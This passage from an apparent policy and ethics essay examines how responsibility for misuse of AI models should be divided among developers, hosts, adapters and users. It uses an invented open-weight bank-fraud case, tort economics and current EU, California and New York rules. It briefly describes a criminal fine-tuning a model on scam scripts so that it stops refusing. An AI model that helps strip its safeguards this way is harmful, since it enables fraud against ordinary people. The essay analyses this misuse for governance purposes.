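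This helps answer the objection, because none of these duties requires the scientist to guarantee what strangers will do. A company that had considered the risk of fraud, limited access where it reasonably could and reported what it noticed would have met the standard, even if the criminal had succeeded.

The duties in *Taking due care* cover only harm that is foreseeable and highly probable. That limit works well for a laboratory but badly for a developer with a very large number of users. Suppose a million people download a model, and each independently has a one in 100,000 chance of using it for a serious fraud. Any particular downloader is almost certainly harmless, but the chance of at least one fraud is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000, or about 99.995%. Whether the harm was "highly probable" depends on whether one considers a single user or all of them, and a developer deciding whether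 to release a model has to consider all of them.

Kuhlau and colleagues later proposed a precautionary principle with a lower threshold. As quoted in *Gain-of-Function Research*, it applies wherever there is "serious and credible concern" about a threat to human health and security, and it obliges "the scientific community" to take precautions. The philosopher Steve Clarke questioned why ordinary cost-benefit analysis would need this supplement, since such an analysis would not obviously ignore a serious and plausible risk. A duty that falls on a whole community also raises the problem of many hands.

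Kuhlau also insists that scientists need the means to take on this responsibility, including ethical training and organisational support (Uppsala University, *Scientists have a responsibility for research that can be used to harm*, 2013). It would be unfair to expect much due care from an engineer whose employer gives him no time for it, and the fault would lie mainly with the employer.

### Accomplices and competitors

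Another reply to the objection is that, although the company is at most an accomplice, accomplices are often guilty. In *Dual use and the ethical responsibility of scientists*, Ehni (2008) uses the concepts of complicity and responsibility to analyse what scientists owe when criminals exploit their results. But complicity in the everyday sense usually involves knowing about a wrong and helping with it. A developer fits that description if it builds a model for scams, or keeps serving a customer after its staff have worked out what he is doing, but the company in the example did neither.

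Douglas offers a looser version in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*. He responds to scientists who say that abstaining is futile because someone else will soon make the same discovery. He argues that even if this is true, a scientist may have reason not to join a group that collectively and wrongfully enables misuse. People reason the same way when they cut their own emissions because of climate change, although no single person's emissions make a significant difference.

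Douglas also doubts that abstaining is always futile. In January 2012, researchers who had made the H5N1 bird flu virus transmissible by air between ferrets agreed with others in the field to stop such work for 60 days. Any of them could have broken the pause, but it lasted a year. A delay of months can be enough time to write a regulation or prepare a defence, and small delays may add up when later discoveries depend on earlier ones.

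The claim that a rival would have released a similar model anyway is therefore a weaker excuse for a developer than it seems. Still, the argument from group wrongdoing works only if the group is doing wrong. If the benefits of open-weight models outweigh the frauds, and there was no reasonable, safer way to provide those benefits, then the developer has not joined in any wrongdoing.

Miller's idea of collective responsibility is stricter. It applies to joint actions, in which each person acts on condition that the others do, toward an end they all know they share. The staff who built the model fit this description, but the company and the criminal do not, so Miller's theory gives no reason to treat the company as the criminal's partner in the fraud. The theory could apply to several developers who undertook together to prevent misuse, as Miller thinks scientists ought to do. However, he expects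 competition to get in the way. A firm that suspects its rival of being less scrupulous is tempted to go ahead, and its scientists may have no say in the decision.

### Leaving misuse to those whose job it is

The company might concede all this and still say that preventing fraud is somebody else's job. Defence lawyers, for example, argue for their own clients and leave it to the legal system to produce fair verdicts. Roger Guillemin, a Nobel laureate in medicine, said something similar about science, that the use and misuse of knowledge were matters for politicians, engineers and technologists. Douglas takes the idea seriously. A specialist body could judge likely uses better than individual scientists could, assess whole categories of research at once, and avoid duplicated work.

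He finds two problems with it. Dividing moral labour this way works only if everyone does their part, and when Douglas was writing in 2014, they often didn't. Ethics committees generally had no instructions to consider whether someone might misuse a study's results, and most funders didn't consider it either. If regulators aren't doing their share, leaving the work to them loses the efficiency that justified it.

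Relying on others to prevent misuse is reasonable only if they exist, are able to act and do act. The company in the fraud case might name four others it relied on. The police exist, but they can't find the criminal. The banks could block suspicious payments, but $30 million got through. The model-sharing site could have checked who was downloading, but it gave the file to a man with a false name. The fourth is a public body that tests models for their usefulness in fraud before release, but the company may operate in a country that has none. The company could have found out most of this beforehand by asking. It therefore can't cite these others as its reason for doing nothing, though it doesn't have to police the internet or run the banks' payment systems itself.

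The other problem would remain even if all four did their jobs perfectly. Douglas argues that where the risk of misuse is clear and severe, scientists should still make at least a cursory check, because it takes little effort and could prevent a great deal of harm. For the company, this might mean spending an afternoon asking the model to write as a bank. Disputes about dual use normally arise only when the risk is clear and severe, so the permission to leave misuse to others does not cover the cases where a developer would want to use it.

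### When every misuse is foreseeable

Recent writers on AI emphasize foresight. Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, argue that developers of civilian AI are morally responsible for reasonably foreseeable uses, including uses in war that they neither intended nor wanted. The test is what a developer could have foreseen, whether or not it did. Suppose a machine kills a stranger whenever I take ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. If I have never heard of the machine, I am not to blame for breathing. But if I throw a rock at someone's head, I can't escape blame by refusing to think about where it will land.

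Trusilo and Danks give good evidence that military uses are foreseeable. The defence contractor Palantir, for instance, demonstrated a battlefield assistant that used an openly available language model from EleutherAI, although nothing suggests that EleutherAI designed the model for war. Such uses may be lawful, so their argument covers more than misuse. They also hold that a developer can reduce or even remove its responsibility by testing what the system lets untrained people do, marking the model so that investigators can trace it, and monitoring for harmful use.

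They give no precise test of what is reasonably foreseeable, because they think they don't need one when almost any civilian AI system could help in a conflict. But that breadth is also the problem with their argument. Hähnel (2024), in *Conceptualizing dual use*, describes an "intentionalist" view on which virtually any object can serve a bad purpose if somebody intends it to. Hähnel favours an approach that also considers an object's properties and social setting, but the observation is hard to deny, and it is especially true of a model that can write anything. Its developer can foresee fraud, blackmail, propaganda, forged references and cruel letters. If foreseeability is enough for responsibility, the developer is responsible for all of them, however carefully the model was released.

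Trusilo and Danks raise the case of the hammer manufacturer, whom nobody holds responsible for what people do with hammers. Foreseeability can't explain why AI developers would be different, because hammer attacks are foreseeable too. They rely on the claim that AI adds to the power of many other technologies at once. This is a claim about the size and novelty of the contribution, much like the one Miller uses to set aside the case of the baseball bat.

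Foreseeability is therefore better for deciding whether a developer must consider a misuse than for deciding how much it must do about it. That has to depend on how bad the misuse would be, how much the model adds to what criminals can already do, and how much a precaution would burden honest users. On these grounds, the company might owe a serious effort to prevent bank fraud and very little to prevent cruel letters, although it can foresee both.

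### Who could have noticed and acted

A developer's good intentions can't show whether it did enough, either. In *When Intent Isn't Enough*, the bioethicist Bryn Williams-Jones argues that ethical debate about AI and research pays too much attention to what researchers intended. He would ask who is in a position to notice a risk and whether they have the means to act on it. Intent still matters because it separates a well-meaning company from one that builds scam tools on purpose.

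The same question helps to assign responsibility among the many people who shape a model. Singhal (2026) argues in *The Conscience Fallacy* that a model's judgment comes from those who produced its data, ranked its answers, wrote its guiding principles and set the thresholds for its safety tests, and that investigators should trace responsibility back to all of them when the model fails. Singhal mainly discusses models said to have "gone rogue", but the tracing works for misuse too. Tracing alone would implicate far too many people, including anyone whose business letters ended up in the training data. Singhal avoids this by holding people to account according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene. The letter writers had none of these. A worker paid to rank answers may have known that the model could imitate a bank, but had no power over its release. The executive who approved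 the release had that power and could have found out what the model could do. In the fraud, investigators would also trace responsibility to the criminal, who supplied the scam scripts for the final round of training.

Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that liability alone cannot deal with harm that nobody was assigned to notice. She draws on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who observed that people escape individual liability by pleading ignorance, hiding behind their employers or pointing to their own powerlessness. Young was writing about injustices such as exploitative working conditions, which can persist without one identifiable culprit, so her argument applies less well to a fraud with an obvious culprit. Buddeberg's other source, the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, is more directly useful. He held that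 people share a responsibility to discover problems, discuss them and make sure that somebody is assigned to solve them.

If everyone has this responsibility, it is too weak to hold anyone to. It is more substantial for a company about to release a model, because the company knows what it is releasing and when, and can contact the site and the banks.

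## Which duties should fall on developers, hosts and users?

Even if everyone shares a responsibility to notice problems, someone still has to divide up the work of dealing with them. The five main grounds for giving a duty to one party over another are control over the harm, knowledge of the risk, the cost of prevention, benefit from the activity, and ability to pay. In the hypothetical bank fraud, these grounds don't all point to the same party, which makes the choice harder.

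### Five grounds and where they lead

The criminal had the most control, since he could have stopped on any day of the three months. The company had a great deal until it released the weights and very little afterwards, and the site had some at the time of the download. Control should therefore affect when a duty applies as well as who holds it. It makes sense to require the company to test its model before release, but much less sense to require it to monitor the file on a stranger's computer.

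Knowledge is also divided among the parties. The developer can learn what the model is able to do, the host can see which account downloaded it, and only the user who misuses it knows why they wanted it. If duties fell only on those who already know about a risk, developers would have a reason not to look for risks, because one that never tested whether its model could be used for fraud would have no duty to prevent it. Duties should instead depend on what each party could find out with reasonable effort.

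The third ground comes mainly from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, whose "cheapest cost avoider" is the party who can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), which he wrote with Jon Hirschoff, uses this idea to defend a test for strict liability. The usual alternative is Judge Learned Hand's test, under which a party is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. A court applying Hand's test has to compare those costs itself, whereas under Calabresi and Hirschoff's test it only has to decide who was best placed to make the comparison and act on the result.

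The criminal could have prevented the fraud at the lowest cost by not committing it, but the authorities can't find him. The party with the next-lowest cost might be the company, which can change one model instead of warning 400,000 people. It might equally be a bank, which could hold a large first payment to an unfamiliar account for a day. Nobody can tell which without figures, and the answer may change as criminals adapt.

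It seems fair to assign duties by benefit, so that whoever profits from a risky activity bears its burdens. This principle works well for a company that sells access to its model but badly for one that gives the weights away, because much of the benefit then goes to honest users, who are too numerous and scattered to take on the job of preventing fraud.

*Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (Fletcher, 1972) gives a different account of fairness. Under its "paradigm of reciprocity", liability depends on how much risk the parties imposed on each other and whether there is an excuse. A pensioner who opens a letter from a fake bank has imposed no risk on the company, so she could have a claim even if the safeguards would have cost more than they saved. An economist would find this hard to accept, and the company would reply that the criminal imposed the risk.

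If duties were assigned by ability to pay, they would fall on whoever is richest, perhaps the cloud company whose machines the developer rented. Wealth is a good reason to choose someone to compensate the victims, but it doesn't help anyone prevent a fraud.

Duties that apply before any harm occurs are meant to prevent it, so they should be assigned mainly by control and the cost of prevention. Benefit and fairness matter more in deciding who should pay afterwards. Ability to pay is relevant to that decision too, but it also affects prevention, because a party with nothing to lose has little reason to be careful.

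### What the experts said

Another way to assign responsibility is to ask experts on AI risk, as Saeri and colleagues did with 272 of them. The experts rated seven kinds of actor from "not at all responsible" to "primarily responsible", but only for the risks they said they knew about. Three of the 24 risks were forms of misuse. For these, 96 experts claimed expertise in disinformation and surveillance, 84 in cyberattacks and weapons, and 93 in fraud and manipulation. The first two rounds took place in autumn 2025, and after each one the experts saw the others' ratings and reasons and could change their own ratings.

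The experts rated developers and governments highest, with users and infrastructure providers below them. They agreed especially often on developers' high ratings for malicious use and the safety of AI systems. Firms that put AI into products or services, which the study calls deployers, ranked in the middle, with moderate to high ratings for many risks. Members of the public who are merely affected by AI got a median of 2 or 3 out of 5 for most risks.

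Unlike the medians, the written comments show that people were answering different questions. One expert on cyberattacks gave deployers the primary responsibility because they hold the access keys, run the networks and respond to incidents. Another, writing about fraud, rated governments "minimally responsible". This expert argued that blaming governments for AI risks is like saying that "judges are responsible for crimes being committed", since a government's job is to hold other people responsible. Most of the panel apparently thought that a government with that job should get a high score. The two sides may still agree about what governments ought to do.

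The study's list of actors also fits misuse poorly. It defines a user as anyone who relies on an AI system without significantly modifying it, which puts an office worker in the same category as a scammer. Model-sharing sites have no category of their own. "Infrastructure provider" covers suppliers of computing power and suppliers of data, although Saeri and colleagues concede that the two have different responsibilities. Banks appear only as part of a sector at risk, although they may be able to stop fraudulent payments.

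Expert opinion would not settle the matter even with better categories. Saeri and colleagues describe the disagreement about responsibility as largely normative, since it concerns how to weigh direct against distant causes and who should be liable, which more data can't resolve. Experts also agreed least in the middle of the scale, where deployers often fall. And the survey didn't ask which precautions work or what they cost. An expert can be right that developers are "primarily responsible" for fraud without knowing whether a particular safeguard is worth $200,000.

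### A case with numbers

Suppose misuse of a model would cause $100 million of harm, and without precautions there is a 1% chance of this each year. The developer can add safeguards that cost $200,000 a year and halve the chance. The host can screen the people who download the model, which costs $100,000 a year and cuts the chance by 40%. These numbers are invented.

| Precautions | Yearly chance of misuse | Expected harm | Cost of precautions | Total cost to society |
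|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1% | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Safeguards only | 0.5% | $500,000 | $200,000 | $700,000 |
| Screening only | 0.6% | $600,000 | $100,000 | $700,000 |
| Both | 0.3% | $300,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 |

Looking for a single cheapest cost avoider doesn't help here. The host prevents more harm per dollar, either precaution alone leaves society with the same total cost, and the best result requires both. (This assumes that screening still removes 40% of whatever risk the safeguards leave. If both precautions mostly stop the same amateurs, the second adds less, and having both is worthwhile only if they bring the chance below 0.4%.)

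Now suppose the law makes the two companies split the cost of all harm equally, whatever precautions they took. Screening saves the host $200,000 a year in expected payments if the developer does nothing, and $100,000 if the developer adds safeguards. The host never loses by screening, so the developer can count on it to screen. Safeguards would then reduce the expected harm from $600,000 to $300,000, but the developer pays for only half of the harm, so it would spend $200,000 to save $150,000. It therefore doesn't add safeguards, and society's costs stay at $700,000.

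Splitting the cost of misuse equally between the two companies gives each less reason to be careful, because each pays the full cost of its own precautions but gets only half of the resulting savings.

Setting duties in advance can fix this. Suppose the developer must add safeguards and the host must screen. A party that breaches its duty pays for all the harm, or half of it if both are in breach. If the host screens, a developer that skips safeguards now expects to pay $600,000 a year to avoid a cost of $200,000. If the developer complies, a host that skips screening expects to pay $500,000 to avoid a cost of $100,000. Both therefore comply, and each would do so even if it expected the other not to.

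A smaller penalty would be enough. A court could charge the developer only for the risk it added. The missing safeguards doubled the chance of misuse from 0.3% to 0.6%, so the developer would owe half of the harm, or $50 million. Its expected payments would be $300,000 a year, which is still more than the safeguards cost.

The lighter penalty also does less damage if the authorities have set the wrong duty. Suppose the safeguards really reduce the chance of misuse by only 30%. With the host screening, they would prevent $180,000 of expected harm a year but cost $200,000, so requiring them would be wasteful. A developer that had to pay in full for any breach would add them anyway, while one that had to pay only for the added risk would leave them out.

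Even if both companies comply with these duties, there is still a 0.3% chance each year that somebody loses $100 million. Neither company would have done anything wrong, and none of the duties would compensate the victims.

### When the developer can't pay

Everything so far assumes that a company in breach can pay. If the developer has only $10 million, that is the most it can lose. Skipping the safeguards then costs it an expected 0.6% of $10 million, or $60,000 a year. That is much less than the $200,000 the safeguards cost, so it breaks the rule. If the misuse happens, at least $90 million of the victims' losses go uncompensated.

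*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models how much care people take when they could cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that costs $100,000 exactly like one that costs $30,000. People in the model weigh the cost of care against what they stand to lose. Under strict liability, those with very few assets take no care, and those with more take more care as their assets grow. Under negligence, care jumps to the efficient level once assets pass a threshold, which is lower than the harm they might cause. The jump occurs because taking enough care removes liability entirely under negligence, but only makes having to pay less likely under strict liability.

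In the invented case, a developer that pays only when it has breached its duty will add the safeguards once 0.6% of its assets exceeds their $200,000 cost, which requires assets of about $33 million. If it must pay for all harm however careful it was, the safeguards only reduce its chance of losing everything from 0.6% to 0.3%, so it would need about $67 million before they were worth buying. A clear duty of care can therefore influence companies that strict liability would not, but it would not influence the company with $10 million.

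The alternative is to regulate the company's conduct directly, without waiting for harm. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell identified four factors that determine which approach is better: whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risk, whether the parties could pay for the harm, whether they might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run.

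For misuse of AI, differences in knowledge usually favour liability over regulation, since a developer generally knows more about its model than an official does. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) likewise finds that regulation falls short because the regulator lacks knowledge. Administrative costs may also favour liability, because courts are needed only when something goes wrong. But two other factors strongly favour regulation. First, a small developer can release a model capable of far more harm than the developer could pay for. Second, victims may not know which model wrote the letter that fooled them, and few would sue over a $5,000 loss without knowing whom to sue.

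Regulation works as well on a poor company as on a rich one if the regulator can stop a release until the safeguards are in place. A fine afterwards would not, because a poor company couldn't pay it. But Shavell points out that a company that only has to follow the rules doesn't pay for the harm it still causes. In the invented case, a developer that adds the safeguards leaves others to bear $300,000 of expected harm a year, and it has no reason to count that harm when deciding whether to release another model.

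Another of Shavell's remedies is to require a minimum level of assets from anyone who wants to take part in a risky activity. Shavell (2005) notes that people who can't pay for the harm they might cause take part in harmful activities too often as well as too carelessly, so keeping some of them out could help. But a minimum would also exclude people who could pay for the expected harm, though not for the worst case. If only companies with $100 million in assets could release models, a small developer would be shut out even if it were willing to buy the safeguards, and only the largest firms would remain.

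Extending liability to a richer party reduces the risk of misuse only if that party can control what the developer does. A parent company often can, but a cloud company that rents out computers may know little about what its customers are training. Making the cloud company pay would therefore help victims more than it would prevent misuse.

Criminal punishment can deter people who have no money to lose, which is partly why it is the main tool against the person who commits the fraud. But it is expensive to impose, as Shavell observes, and prison deters only people who think they might be caught. Compulsory liability insurance is another option, though its effect on how carefully customers act depends on how well insurers can monitor them. Shavell thinks the flaws in each remedy are a reason to combine them.

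### Why regulating only one firm can backfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a game-theoretic model to show that putting the duty only on companies that adapt a general-purpose model, and not on its developer, can make the product less safe than having no rule at all. A regulator might reasonably prefer this arrangement because adapters know how customers will use the product.

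The players are a regulator, a developer (the "generalist") and one or more adapters ("domain specialists"). The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for the developer's model, the adapter's product, or both. The developer and adapter then bargain over how to share the revenue. Next, the developer decides how much to invest in the model's safety and performance, and the adapter decides how much to add. If either firm walks away, both get nothing. Otherwise the product goes on sale, and it earns more the safer it is and the better it performs.

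The simplest version leaves out performance and assumes that revenue equals the product's final level of safety, that each firm's cost equals the square of the safety it adds, and that the firms share the revenue equally. The results below use the minimum levels from Laufer and colleagues' examples.

| Rule | Safety the developer adds | Safety the adapter adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Adapter's profit |
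|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Product must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Model must reach 0.5, product must reach 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the developer and the adapter each add 0.25 of safety and stop, because adding more would cost each firm more than its half of the extra revenue. The regulator then requires the finished product to reach 0.49, slightly below its current total of 0.5. The developer now knows that the adapter must make up any shortfall, so it invests nothing and still takes half of the revenue. The adapter provides all 0.49 itself because a tiny profit is better than none. The product's safety therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.49, and the adapter loses nearly all of its profit.

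Laufer and colleagues prove that, in the safety-only game with these squared costs, some weak minimum on the adapter alone will backfire whenever both firms get a share of the revenue. The larger the developer's share, the wider the range of minimums that backfire. A minimum can't backfire if it is at or above the level of safety the firms would have reached without it. The researchers also solved 49,686 versions of a game that includes performance, and again found backfiring when the rule was weak and fell mainly on the adapter.

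The last row of the table is more encouraging. When both firms must meet a suitable safety minimum, safety doubles and both earn more. They could have agreed to this without a regulator, but the developer couldn't trust the adapter to keep the agreement. The adapter moves last and would gain by cutting back once the developer had invested. A rule that binds both firms makes the adapter's promise credible. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

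The model contains no criminals, victims or liability, and its firms always obey the rules, so it may apply only partly to misuse. Its most important assumption is that safer products earn more. This is plausible for a medical chatbot, whose customers want it to be safe, but much less plausible for safeguards against fraud, which mostly protect non-customers and sometimes annoy customers. If safety earned nothing, neither firm in the model would provide any unless a rule required it, so a weak rule couldn't make things worse. The danger that a weak rule will backfire is therefore greatest where companies already have some reason to prevent misuse, such as their reputation or the threat of a lawsuit.

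In the model, the adapter can also only add to the developer's safety, but the criminal in the bank fraud removed safeguards by training the AI system to stop refusing. The model further treats safety as a single quantity that either firm can supply, whereas a developer's refusal training and a host's identity checks stop different people.

Even so, the equal split in the invented case produced the same kind of behaviour without any of these assumptions. The developer left out its safeguards because it could rely on the host to screen. A regulator that places a duty on one company should expect the others to do less, and may need to give them duties too.

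### Duties that each party could carry

The judgment-proof problem is a reason to enforce developers' main duties before release. Those duties should depend on what the model can do and how widely the developer will release it. A company's size is a poor guide, because the $10 million developer's model could do as much harm as anyone else's. Small developers would find these duties hard to meet, and a public body could help by supplying ready-made tests.

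Adapters should have a duty to leave the developer's safeguards in place unless they can replace them with something as good. The Laufer model cannot accommodate this duty. For example, a company that builds a tool to train bank staff may have a legitimate reason to make a model write fake letters. It could replace the safeguard against writing them by restricting the tool to those staff.

A host's duties depend on what the developer tells it. If one downloader in 100,000 is a criminal, checking everyone would inconvenience a great many honest people for each criminal caught. It would be more sensible to check only people downloading models that tests have shown to be unusually useful for serious crime. The host can't run all of those tests itself, so the developer would have to share its results when it uploads the model. Acting on reports is less burdensome and could be required for every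 file.

Ordinary users should have few duties beyond not misusing the system, since they can't inspect or change most of what they use. Those who want access to more dangerous abilities could reasonably be required to give their real names, say what they intend to do and keep their passwords safe. A criminal will lie about their name and intentions, but a host has some chance of catching a false name at the time of the download, before anyone has lost money.

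## What do laws and official guidance require before release?

Lawmakers have so far given most of the binding duties to developers, especially the few that build the most capable models. The European Union, California and New York have passed such laws, while the main US federal document on misuse is a voluntary draft. Most of these rules address disasters such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks, so they would have done little about the invented bank fraud.

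### Developers in the European Union

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. The Act calls a developer a "provider", a term that also covers anyone who has someone else develop a model and markets it under their own name, even for free.

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's current text of the Act, requires providers of general-purpose models to keep records of how they trained and tested each model and to show them to the authorities on request. Providers must record their test results, but the article doesn't require them to test for misuse. They must also give adapters enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. The article's other main duties, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, have little to do with misuse. Providers of models with public weights and a free and open-source licence are exempt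 from keeping these records and informing adapters, unless the models pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

Systemic risks are dangers that are specific to the most capable models, significantly affect the EU market and can spread at scale, according to the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. The EU AI Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can add others. Providers of these models must evaluate them, including by attacking them as a misuser might, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. According to Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, those include risks from other people's use of the model. Providers must also report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.

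In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission lists weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights as examples of large-scale harm. A $30 million bank fraud with 6,000 victims doesn't obviously belong on this list. It could count as harmful manipulation, but it may have too few victims, because the Act defines the risk partly by its scale.

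These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order measures to reduce risk, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission describes technical talks with providers as its "first tool of choice" and keeps the formal powers for cases where talks aren't enough.

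The largest possible fine would exceed the total assets of the $10 million developer in the previous section, so the fine has the same weakness as liability. An order to withdraw the model avoids that problem if the company still controls it.

Nobody has to approve a general-purpose model before its release. The Act generally does not cover research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. But providers must notify the Commission once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so the AI Office can start asking questions early.

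### The Code of Practice

Article 55 is short and may leave companies unsure what counts as adequate testing. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives more detail in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third applies only to the few providers whose models pose systemic risk.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must still meet the underlying duties and show the Commission another adequate way of doing so. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainty and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*.

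Signing the Code gives a provider a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but the AI Office can still disagree. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the Act in July, says that such codes have "limited legal effect" and that following one doesn't create a presumption that the provider has obeyed the law. The Code is therefore not a safe harbour, meaning a rule that shields anyone who has met stated duties.

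### A ban that names the misuse

The EU's most specific duty to prevent misuse is the Omnibus's ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026 and treats providers and users differently.

A provider breaks the ban if it markets a system for that purpose. It also breaks the ban if such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of using the system without significant modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse, including attempts to get around them, and the provider must correct misuse that it observes or that others report. The Omnibus suggests measures such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. A user breaks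 the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the images.

This rule is close to the kind of duty the philosophical arguments support, since the provider owes only reasonable precautions and can comply even if somebody defeats them. A provider that has given up control of the system also has to do less under the rule. The standard for a reasonable correction depends on how the provider released the system, and the Omnibus specifically mentions open-source releases.

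National authorities enforce the ban in most cases. The AI Office enforces it when the same company supplies both the system and the underlying general-purpose model, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or the lower of the two for smaller companies.

The ban concerns AI systems, so it is less clear what it requires of a developer that publishes only a model and leaves others to build the product. It is also unclear how much retraining is significant under the words "without requiring significant technical modification". If a few hours count, the provider of an open-weight image generator has an easy defence.

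A similar ban on fraud tools would be harder to write. An inspector can test whether an image generator will produce a nude picture of a named person. Asking a text generator for a letter from a bank would reveal little about fraud, because real and fake letters look much alike.

### Developers in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require standardised safety and transparency disclosures from developers of frontier models. These are models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

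Before deploying a new frontier model, a developer must publish a report that covers the model's intended uses and any restrictions on use. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

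New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendments adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law and receive companies' reports. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the department will have broad authority to make and enforce rules, so New York may end up requiring more than California.

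Large developers in both states mostly choose the content of their own duties. Davis Polk (2026) summarises New York's main requirement as a duty to "implement, publish, and adhere to" a framework. The state can therefore punish a company for breaking a promise about testing, but a company can limit its obligations by promising less. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among regulators on publishing such frameworks. This consensus does not settle how much safety a framework should promise.

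The penalties are also small for companies of this size. A company with $500 million in annual revenue would lose 0.2% of it to a $1 million penalty. If its framework promises a safeguard that costs $200,000, skipping it saves money on average unless the chance of a $1 million penalty is above 20%. Bad publicity may deter such a company more than the fine does.

Neither law would have applied to the bank fraud, even if the developer had been large enough. California defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in one of a few ways, such as by giving expert help with a biological weapon or by committing a crime like theft without meaningful human supervision. The fraud cost $30 million, and a human ran it. Even a $2 billion theft would not meet the last condition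 if a person closely supervised the model.

New York also lets a developer's incident report describe the limits of what the developer knows when an unaffiliated third party has modified the model, according to Hochul's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). This is fair, since the company in the example couldn't have known what the criminal did on his own computers, but it means officials may learn least about this kind of misuse.

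### When an adapter takes on the duties

Someone who adapts an AI model can become a provider under the EU's AI Act either by changing a general-purpose model or by building a system for a high-risk use.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, anyone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* says the guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. It also says they let the vast majority of developers build on existing models without an excessive burden.

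The one-third threshold is a sensible protection for small firms, but it is poor at finding dangerous modifications because training a model to stop refusing takes very little computing power compared with the original training. The criminal's last round of training on scam scripts would have used far less than a third of the original computing power, so it would not have made the criminal the provider of a general-purpose model. A company that removed a model's refusals and sold the result would not have become a provider either.

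High-risk uses are those listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants or assessing who gets credit, and certain safety functions in regulated products. Under *Article 25*, in the European Commission's current text, an adapter becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes another system in a way that makes it high-risk. The adapter must then meet all of a provider's duties, including managing the risks of foreseeable misuse.

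The original provider stops being the provider of that particular system, but the Omnibus now specifies that it must still supply technical documentation, tell the adapter about known limitations and failures, and give targeted access for testing. It can be fined if it fails to do so. Widder and Nafus recommended similar connections between firms after interviewing AI engineers.

However, a provider can avoid the duty to help by clearly specifying that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. An adapter that does so anyway gets no help from the provider under this rule and must meet the provider's duties alone. This resembles the arrangement that can backfire in the model by Laufer and colleagues, where the developer invests less because the adapter must make up the difference. A separate paragraph reduces this danger by requiring anyone who supplies a general-purpose model for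 a high-risk system to agree in writing on what information and access to provide, even if the model is open-source.

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products, but the Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. In the meantime, adapters can use a new AI Office channel to report developers of general-purpose models that break the rules, for instance by withholding information they owe.

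### Hosts and cloud companies

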